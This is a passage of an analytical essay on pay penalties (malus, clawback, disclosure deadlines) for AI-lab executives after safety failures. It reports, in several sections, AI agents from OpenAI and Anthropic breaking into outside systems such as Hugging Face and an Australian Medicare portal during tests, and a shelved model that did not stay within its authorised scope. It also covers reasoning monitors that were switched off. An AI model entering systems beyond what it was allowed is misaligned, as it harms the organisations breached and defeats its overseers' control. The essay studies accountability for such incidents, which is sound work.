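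OpenAI also wasn't monitoring its models' written reasoning in these tests, although it already did so in many training runs and in most internal coding work. It says that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The monitor it had in July would probably have done worse, because OpenAI later improved its monitoring using what it had learned from the attack. But even a weaker monitor would have given the security team some chance of noticing, and a reasonable director who knew about the May incident would have wanted one running.

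Deciding whose pay to reduce is harder. The on-call staff gave advice that turned out badly, but they may have had neither the authority to stop the run nor a rule for when to stop it. They had also identified the message board by the end of June, while the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it in early July, according to OpenAI. Under the risk-management clause, the better candidates are whoever decided to run the tests without monitoring and the executive who ran incident response, because the warning did not get past the on-call staff. OpenAI has not named either of them.

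METR's investigation does not fill this gap. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period begins on the day the tests resumed, so it leaves out the May sighting and the June advice. The investigators studied how the agents behaved and had six days on site. METR has since argued for independent inquiries into the causes of such incidents, and these inquiries could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A pay committee would need an inquiry that also covered the managers and had access to their messages from May onwards.

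### Anthropic's contractor

Anthropic's three incidents happened in test environments run by Irregular, the security company that had also tested GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic wrote the instructions telling the models they had no internet access. The models did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and Anthropic says neither company knew this until July.

Either company could have caught the mistake. Anthropic lists checks that both neglected, such as testing every connection before the evaluation and reading the records more thoroughly afterwards. It is not public which company had agreed to make those checks, or whether the two had discussed it.

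A pay clause at Anthropic could not reduce the pay of Irregular's staff, just as OpenAI could not have penalised Microsoft's staff. The incident clause applies when the developer's model enters an outsider's system, regardless of who set up the machine or who was to blame, so executives could not protect their pay by hiring someone else to run the dangerous tests. Under the risk-management clause, a committee would look at the Anthropic executive who oversaw the contract and ask whether anyone had been told to check the connection. Anthropic could also make part of Irregular's fee depend on proof that each test environment is sealed.

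Anthropic wrote that, in keeping with "a blameless postmortem culture", it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". In a blameless postmortem, staff explain what went wrong without fear of punishment, so that the company can learn the real cause. A pay penalty could prevent this, because an engineer who expects to lose shares over a setting she forgot to check has a good reason not to mention it.

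The conflict is smaller if penalties fall on executives because of their role, as they do under the incident clause. The company could also promise employees that nothing they tell the reviewers will reduce their own pay unless they lie. That would let a few careless people keep their shares, but finding the other open connections seems worth it.

### How long each company took to tell its victims

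The dates look quite different depending on whether one counts from the break-in or from the day the company found out.

| Episode | Break-in | Company found out | Company told the victim | Public learned of the company's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July, from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's three incidents | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though it had not yet reached one victim | 30 July, from Anthropic |
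| Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 or 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, from the Australian government |

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it discovered that its agents were responsible, but Hugging Face had already announced the attack. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI's prompt disclosure deserves some credit, but less than Anthropic's, because the two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything.

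OpenAI was slow to notify the government of the Medicare break-in. Its notice came 84 days after the break-in, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), and about a month after OpenAI discovered it. OpenAI said it had spent that month "validating and investigating the facts". It then emailed an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, shows that staff first saw the email the next afternoon and that the prime minister's office heard nine days after it arrived. The government caused the delay in informing the prime minister's office, though a phone call from OpenAI to a senior official would probably have prevented it.

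As drafted, the misstatement clause treats a company that reports in three days no better than one that takes a month, because a company that says nothing gives no false account. OpenAI's email described the intrusion and offered a briefing, and no public evidence contradicts what the email said about patient records.

On 26 August, two weeks after logging the Medicare break-in, OpenAI published a long account of the Hugging Face attack that did not mention Medicare. The post is about one named incident and does not claim that there were no others, so it probably counts as silence rather than a half-truth. In early September, Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, about a week before the government received formal notice. The clause could apply if Altman knew about the portal and assured Marles that OpenAI had its agents under control, but the public accounts don't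 record what he knew or said.

Under the risk-management clause, a committee could treat the cases differently. It could reduce Anthropic's penalty by treating the company's quick notice as evidence that its response worked, even though its testing had failed. It could also treat the month that passed before the Medicare notice as a separate failure. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had problems with its protocols, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian report that relays the BBC.

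### A deadline for telling the victim

A clause with a fixed deadline would leave less to the committee:

> If the company learns that one of its models has probably entered an organisation's systems without permission, it must tell that organisation within three days. It must make every reasonable effort to reach someone who can act on the warning, and it may send the details later. For each day it is late, it must cancel 0.5% of the share award of the executive responsible for incident response, up to 20%.

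OpenAI would have met the deadline for Hugging Face. Anthropic would have met it for two organisations, and its continuing efforts to find the third should count as reasonable. Counting from 11 August, the Medicare notice was due on 14 August and came 27 days late. The executive would lose 13.5% of her award, or $135,000 if it were worth $1 million.

OpenAI could object that it was reviewing billions of test and training runs and could not warn an organisation about every strange log entry. The word "probably" allows for some checking. A false alarm could also waste days of an organisation's time, since the agency that runs Medicare's portal needed several days to confirm the flaw. But a preliminary warning lets the victim start checking at once, and someone else may be using the same flaw until it does.

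The deadline starts when a break-in is discovered, so an executive could avoid it by never looking for one. If it started at the break-in instead, Anthropic would have been about three months late on the day it began its review, which might have discouraged it from beginning. The risk-management clause is a better way to deal with slow detection, since it lets a committee ask why nobody noticed the Medicare entry for almost eight weeks.

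The incident clause creates a stronger temptation to hide a break-in, because every officer loses money once it becomes known. Suppose the fixed share is 10% of the award, and the company halves it for prompt disclosure. An officer who reports the incident loses 5%. If she hides it, she loses 10% only if someone finds out, so she does better by hiding it whenever she thinks the chance of discovery is below 50%. If she would lose 50% of the award when a hidden incident was discovered, she would do better by hiding it only if she thought that chance was below 10%.

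Those chances can be very low. The two victims in Anthropic's incidents had noticed nothing, and the Australian government's systems also failed to detect the agent. The discount for prompt disclosure therefore needs a much larger penalty for concealment alongside it. Disclosure can also help other companies find their own incidents, which is another reason to treat it generously. Anthropic found its three only because OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

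### What the authorities have found

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare incident. The review did not lead to a penalty for OpenAI. Head Topics reported that the agent had broken no current law and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government plans to require companies to report such incidents within a set time, and it expects to give those that report promptly some protection from penalties. This protection would be similar to the discount described above.

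The review also proposed a new offence, which a company would commit if its model caused harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The incident clause is stricter because it has no reasonable-steps defence. A drafter could add one, but the committee would then have to decide which steps were reasonable, and the clause would become another version of the risk-management clause.

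California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of knowingly testing a dangerous product without proper oversight and misleading the public about it. The state relies on its Unfair Competition Law and claims that OpenAI is a public nuisance. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab", and pointed to its published reports and strengthened safeguards.

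These are allegations, so they would not support a pay penalty by themselves. The most useful allegation for a committee is that OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and with constant oversight. OpenAI has since admitted that its reasoning monitors were not running on the tests behind the attack. If someone at the company did promise before July that all its testing would have constant oversight, the misstatement clause would cover that person. The news reports do not quote the assurance or give its date, so a committee would have to start with the complaint and the statements it cites.

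California is seeking $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000, a very small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The court may count differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices. By comparison, a fixed 10% cut to a $1 million award for each of three officers would cost those officers $300,000 in total.

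The clause suggested earlier for official investigations would not have applied to Bonta's investigation, because it covers only people who approved a release, and he was investigating a test. The clause should apply to any official investigation of a safety incident and cover the people who approved the activity being investigated.

### The release that OpenAI shelved

In late September, OpenAI shelved the public release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The decision came days after the news of the Australian break-in, so public pressure may have played a part. The motive hardly matters for a pay clause, because OpenAI withheld a model after poor test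 results, which is what safety promises are supposed to achieve.

On the public facts, none of the five clauses applies, and none should. OpenAI did not deploy the model, so it did not need sign-off or have to publish a model card. No one is reported to have given a false account of the tests. A committee could not reasonably call the decision a failure of risk management, and the list of incidents does not include bad test results.

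The incident clause gives executives a small incentive to shelve such a model. Suppose an officer would lose a fixed 10% of her $1 million award after a listed incident, and releasing the model would raise the chance of one by 20 percentage points. Shelving it would spare her an expected loss of $20,000. But if she also owns $20 million of the company's shares and the delay lowers their price by 1%, shelving the model costs her $200,000. The clause encourages the right decision, but she would need reasons beyond her own finances to make it.

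Other parts of her pay could have the opposite effect. If her bonus depended on an October launch, she would lose it by rightly delaying a model because of its safety tests. The directors could prevent this by treating the launch target as met in such cases, provided that they see the test results.

The clause could also have penalized executives for the tests that led to the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. All three sets of break-ins happened while a developer was testing or evaluating its models, and none happened after a release. If Astra had entered an outsider's system during its tests, every executive officer would have lost pay, even though the company shelved the model because of what the tests showed. Executives could reduce that risk by running fewer or easier tests, but they would then know less about the model when deciding whether to release it.

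Exempting all tests from pay penalties would be a mistake, because the attack on Hugging Face was no less harmful for having happened during a test. A narrower exception would apply if an independent expert had confirmed, shortly before the test, that the agents could not reach the internet and that someone was watching them. Anthropic would not have qualified in April, because nobody had checked the connection. OpenAI would not have qualified in July, because it had done its own isolation testing and left its monitors off. The exception would give executives who wanted to protect their pay a reason to order the check, which might have prevented Anthropic's three incidents.

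## Who would have lost pay, and how much

Within ten days of the break-in at Hugging Face, the public knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. It took two and a half years for a jury to hear Murati's account of what Altman had told her about GPT-4 Turbo's approval. If an executive had received a share award in the month of each failure, the company could have cancelled nearly all of the Hugging Face award when the facts came out, but little more than a third of the GPT-4 Turbo award. Faster disclosure would not always have made a penalty effective, because some of the executives whom the clauses would cover had almost no deferred pay, and others owned so many shares outright that they would hardly have noticed the loss.

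### How much was still unvested

If a four-year award vests in equal monthly instalments, the unvested share after m months is 1 − m/48. An award made in November 2022, the month of the India test, would have been 19 months old when the *New York Times* reported the test in June 2024, and about 60% of it would still have been unvested. If the directors had learned of the test only from *The New Yorker* in April 2026, after 41 months, about 15% would still have been unvested.

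The table applies the formula to each episode, assuming the person received an award in the month of the conduct. The last column gives the month when the award fully vests, after which only clawback could recover any of it.

| Episode | Month of conduct | Facts became public | Months between | Still unvested | Only clawback from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India test | November 2022 | June 2024 | 19 | 60% | November 2026 |
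| Statement about three GPT-4 features | December 2022 | March 2025 | 27 | 44% | December 2026 |
| Computing power for Superalignment | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 | 79% | July 2027 |
| Statement about GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | May 2026 | 30 | 38% | November 2027 |
| GPT-4o tests | May 2024 | July 2024 | 2 | 96% | May 2028 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro card | March 2025 | March 2025 | 0 | 100% | March 2029 |
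| o3 tests | April 2025 | April 2025 | 0 | 100% | April 2029 |
| xAI's framework | May 2025 | May 2025 | 0 | 100% | May 2029 |
| Anthropic's narrower security standard | May 2025 | May 2025 | 0 | 100% | May 2029 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards | February 2026 | February 2026 | 0 | 100% | February 2030 |
| Anthropic's three break-ins | April 2026 | July 2026 | 3 | 94% | April 2030 |
| Medicare portal | June 2026 | September 2026 | 3 | 94% | June 2030 |
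| Hugging Face | July 2026 | July 2026 | 0 | 100% | July 2030 |

Anyone could see that a promised document was missing on the day it was due, before any of the pay at stake had vested. What people said inside a company took the longest to become public. Malus, which cancels only unvested pay, is therefore most effective against the most visible failures and least effective against a false account given to a director or a colleague, which may be the worse offence.

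For new recruits, the figures for short delays are slightly too low. Usually nothing vests in the first year, so a recruit's award would have been 100% unvested for any delay of less than 12 months. OpenAI's terms can vary between awards, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation*, so the table is only a guide to what OpenAI staff had at stake.

The table also counts only one award, while many senior employees receive a new one every year. Someone who gets an equal four-year award each January has 2.5 awards unvested just after the latest one (all of that award, plus three-quarters, half and a quarter of the previous three). This falls to 1.5 by the following January, when she receives another. If the company may take the penalty from any unvested shares, as British banks may, it has between 1.5 and 2.5 awards to draw on, however old the failure is. If the clause allows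 a penalty only on the award from the year of the failure, 15% of that award is left after 41 months. This choice of wording matters more than any of the delays in the table, although the broader clause helps only while the person still works there.

A rising share price can also make up for receiving only part of an award. Anthropic valued its shares at $17.66 at the end of 2025 and sold them to the public at $83 less than a year later. A quarter of an award at $83 a share is worth more than the whole award at $17.66.

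### Chief executives with little deferred pay

The clauses cover Altman more often than anyone else. Depending on the evidence, he could have faced a penalty over the statement about the three features, the rushed tests of GPT-4o and the 2026 break-ins. But he owns no shares in OpenAI and his salary is about $76,000 a year, according to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*, so malus would have cancelled nothing. A penalty of 25% of his annual salary would have been about $19,000, and even four years' salary is only about $304,000.

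Most of Altman's wealth is in other companies, including Reddit and Stripe, and OpenAI has no claim on it. His co-founder Greg Brockman had a stake in OpenAI worth nearly $30 billion in 2026. Altman now says he should have taken shares too. If OpenAI gives him some, the directors could make them conditional on safety from the start, which would be much easier than adding conditions later.

Musk's loss is also hard to estimate. Under the sliding penalty suggested for late documents, xAI's 102-day delay would have cost the responsible executive, by default Musk, 10.2% of that year's share award. But xAI was a private company in 2025 and did not publish his pay. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, paid him $54,080 that year, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025*. If the penalty had applied to that salary instead, he would have lost about $5,500.

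SpaceX has also promised Musk restricted shares with extra votes if its market value reaches $7.5 trillion and it puts a million people on Mars. A board could cancel some of these shares, but he may never earn them anyway. He might worry more about losing the votes than the money.

At Google, the responsible person would be the DeepMind executive in charge of model cards, whose pay is not public. The pay of Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, shows why a penalty clause must specify which pay its percentage applies to. The Straits Times reported his 2025 pay as $10.9 million, of which $8.8 million was for personal security. By another official measure, "compensation actually paid", it was $213.9 million, partly because his unvested shares had risen in value. A 10% penalty would be about $210,000 on the first figure, excluding security, and $21 million on the second.

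### What listed companies already recover

Companies listed in the United States must recover certain pay from executive officers after restating their accounts. This rule already applied to Microsoft and Alphabet, and it began to apply to SpaceX when it listed in June 2026 and to Anthropic when it listed in November. It did not apply to OpenAI, because Altman decided against a listing in 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*). None of these episodes led a company to restate its accounts, so it made no difference whether the company was listed.

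Anthropic's policy allows it to recover pay after a financial restatement, according to Financial Express. A break-in by one of its models would not alone trigger recovery. If Anthropic copied the federal rule closely, the policy would also not cover most of its executives' shares, because they vest with time and the company's listing.

Microsoft has gone further, though for cybersecurity rather than AI safety. In May 2024 it said it would base part of its senior leaders' pay on progress in cybersecurity. A US government review had just found that avoidable errors at Microsoft had allowed a break-in that exposed officials' email. In June, Brad Smith told Congress that cybersecurity would decide a third of the individual-performance part of each senior leader's bonus.

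That policy would not have covered the India test, which took place 18 months earlier and was not a failure of cybersecurity, but it suggests that directors can assess something other than profit when they set pay. According to Microsoft's 2024 proxy statement, its annual report to shareholders on pay and voting, chief executive Satya Nadella asked for a smaller cash bonus because of the security failures, and the directors cut it from about $10.7 million to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose to $79.1 million, because most of it was in shares. The cut reduced his total pay by about 6.5%.

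### The scale of a penalty at Anthropic

Anthropic's share sale provides real figures for a worked example of how much pay executives could lose. Nothing in the public record shows that Dario Amodei or the finance chief, Krishna Rao, was to blame for the three break-ins by Claude models, but the incident clause would still cover both men because it applies to every executive officer.

At the end of 2025 Amodei held 1,717,000 unvested restricted stock units, each a promise of one share at a later date, according to Financial Express. They were worth $30.3 million at $17.66 a share. One-twelfth were due to vest on 20 February 2026, with the rest following every quarter. If the instalments are equal, four would have vested by 20 November, leaving 1,144,667 units. Those would be worth $95.0 million at the $83 offer price reported by Mint, and a 25% penalty would cost him $23.8 million.

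Rao would lose far more. When he joined in 2024, he received 14 million options to buy shares at $1.30 each. At the end of 2025, 20 months later, 8,166,670 of them had not vested, almost exactly the 28/48 the formula gives. By the end of November 2026, the unvested part should be 17/48, or about 4.96 million options. At the offer price each is worth $81.70, so together they are worth $405 million, and a 25% penalty would cost him $101 million.

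| Executive | Pay used for the calculation | 25% penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | SpaceX salary in 2025, $54,080 | $13,520 |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI salary, about $76,000 | $19,000 |
| Dario Amodei | Unvested share units from 2025, $95.0 million | $23.8 million |
| Krishna Rao | Unvested options from 2024, $405 million | $101 million |

Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, would therefore lose over four times as much as Amodei, its chief executive, after an accident in a test of the company's models. The difference arises because Rao has a large hiring award that has not finished vesting. Both men received further awards in 2026, but even if none of those had vested by the end of November, Rao would have had about $633 million at stake and Amodei about $430 million. A drafter could correct this by setting the penalty as a fixed sum for each role, or by reducing it for officers who had no authority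 over the models.

The timing of the share sale also affects how much pay was open to malus, because Amodei's units could not vest until the registration statement for the sale took effect, however long he had worked. When Anthropic disclosed the break-ins in July, all 1,717,000 units were therefore still open to malus, although the dates for two instalments had passed. Anthropic stated on the cover of its prospectus that it could not sell any shares before the statement took effect, so by the time the public bought shares in November, the condition had been met and the two overdue instalments had vested together.

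Most of the share units Anthropic gives its staff carry the same condition, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. A company preparing to list can therefore lose much of its power to cancel pay in a single day. If it has an investigation open, it should freeze the vesting of the people involved before that day.

A $23.8 million penalty might not influence Amodei, because it is only about 0.12% of the value of his reported holding. Financial Express gives that holding as 245,259,100 shares, including some options, share units and shares that he only votes on behalf of others. They are worth $20.4 billion at the offer price, so a ten-cent rise in the share price would make up for the penalty.

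Amodei and the other founders have also pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic shares to charity. If the pledge covers the unvested units, charities would lose about $19 million from the penalty and Amodei less than $5 million. A penalty would still have an effect, but mainly through the public finding against a chief executive, which would embarrass him and might worry customers and recruits.

A company could put a founder's vested shares at risk only with his agreement. He could place some of them in an account the company controls and agree to forfeit them if a trigger applied. If Amodei did this with 1% of his reported holding, he would have about $204 million at stake, more than twice the value of the unvested units from 2025.

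The directors who decide Amodei's pay are at least well placed to learn what went wrong. Financial Express reports that Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, chairs the compensation committee. He also sits on the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so he might have to judge a failure that his own safety committee should have prevented.

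### One officer or a whole team

A company could spread the $23.8 million penalty over the team that ran the tests instead of taking it all from one officer. If the team had 100 people, each would lose $238,000. If a typical member had $1 million in unvested shares and little other wealth, losing $238,000 would hurt her much more than losing $23.8 million would hurt a billionaire.

The engineer would also have much less power than the officer to prevent the failure. If the officer ordered an independent check of the test environment that lowered the chance of a break-in by 10 percentage points, his expected loss would fall by about $2.4 million. If the engineer's extra care lowered the chance by 0.1 percentage points, her expected loss would fall by $238. The penalty therefore gives her hardly any reason to be careful, though she may be careful anyway.

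Team penalties encourage colleagues to check each other's work, which could help in a group of five who can all see the same controls. But in a group of 100, an engineer who reported a problem would lose as much as the manager who ignored her. It seems better to penalise the responsible officer first, and to reduce an engineer's pay only for something she did herself.

Junior staff would still have a lot of pay at risk if a company wrote the clause broadly. In mid-2026, Anthropic had $23.7 billion in unrecorded costs for staff share units, which it expected to record over about two years on average. Much of this pay belongs to people who had no say over a launch date or the design of a test. A clause aimed at whoever has the most unvested pay could easily penalise a recent recruit and spare a founder.

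### When an executive leaves

Executives who resign normally forfeit their unvested shares, so people who have left OpenAI, such as Murati and Sutskever, could now lose pay only through clawback, which takes back pay already received.

Dismissal can instead bring an executive extra pay. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed new severance terms with its top executives. If it dismisses Amodei without cause, or he resigns for "good reason" under the agreement, he receives two years' salary and an extra 12 months of vesting on his time-based awards. If either happened at the end of November, the extra vesting would give him four more instalments of his 2025 units, worth $47.5 million at the offer price, which is twice the penalty calculated above.

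The directors could therefore increase an executive's vested pay by dismissing him over a safety failure that did not count as cause. Adding such failures to the definition of cause would solve this, but the outcome would then depend on the disputed meaning of "cause". It would be simpler to hold back the extra shares while an investigation is open and subtract any penalty before releasing them.

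Vested shares that an employee still holds are easier to recover than money she has spent. Private companies have considerable control over when staff can sell. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* describes a 2025 buyback in which people with at least two years at Anthropic, including some who had left, could each sell up to a fifth of their shares, for a maximum of $2 million. OpenAI announced a sale for its employees in 2026 at $687.69 a share, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*. A company running such a sale could hold back the proceeds of anyone under investigation, if the terms of the award allowed it.

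A listing weakens this control, but not immediately. Mint reports that Anthropic let its staff sell 10% of their shares on the first day and will let them sell another 35% after its first quarterly results. After that, most must schedule sales in advance, and many must wait 60 days between scheduling a sale and making it. These rules exist to prevent insider trading, but they also mean that an employee will still hold at least 55% of her shares for some months. A safety clause could use the same method by requiring executives to keep part of each instalment for two or three years after it vests.

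### Taking back pay that employees already own

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Section 221 of California's Labor Code forbids employers to take back wages that an employee has earned and been paid. Employees cannot waive this protection. The law is less settled on how far it covers shares. A company that recovers pay because Rule 10D-1 requires it can argue that federal law overrides state law. A company that used its own safety clause could not make that argument, because no federal rule requires a clawback after a safety failure.

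Malus has stronger legal support. In 2009 the California Supreme Court ruled that Citigroup could keep restricted shares that a stockbroker had taken as part of his pay, because he resigned before they vested and so had not met the condition for earning them. An AI developer could rely on the same reasoning if, from the start, it made vesting conditional on the employee not having caused a defined safety failure. It would have more trouble adding that condition to shares it had already awarded.

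An employee can lose more in a clawback than she gained from the award, because she has already paid tax on it. Suppose shares worth $100,000 vest and she pays $40,000 in tax on them. If the company later claws back the full $100,000, she is $40,000 worse off than if she had never received the shares, and she may not be able to recover the tax. Rule 10D-1 requires companies to recover the pre-tax amount. A safety clause could instead recover only the after-tax amount, at least when the employee was not personally at fault.

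The exit terms that caused the scandal of May 2024 let OpenAI cancel shares that former employees already owned. Later that month, OpenAI wrote to those employees that it had not cancelled their vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. After that assurance, it could hardly take their shares for a new reason, so a clawback clause would realistically have to apply only to new awards, and only to people who accepted it in advance.

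The old terms worried employees partly because they would have been easy to use. A private company keeps the record of who owns its shares, so it can cancel vested shares without suing anybody. A safety clause that used this power would need strict limits. It could be limited to executives and require a finding by directors who are not managers. It should also state that criticising the company or reporting a failure is never grounds for a penalty.

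Given these obstacles, a developer that wanted to penalise old failures would do better to delay vesting than to rely on clawback. It could hold back a quarter of every monthly instalment until the end of the sixth year. In the India case, this would have raised the unvested share of a November 2022 award from 60% to 70% in June 2024, and from 15% to 36% in April 2026. Executives would probably ask for more shares in return for the longer wait, and a rival could try to recruit them by offering the same pay sooner.
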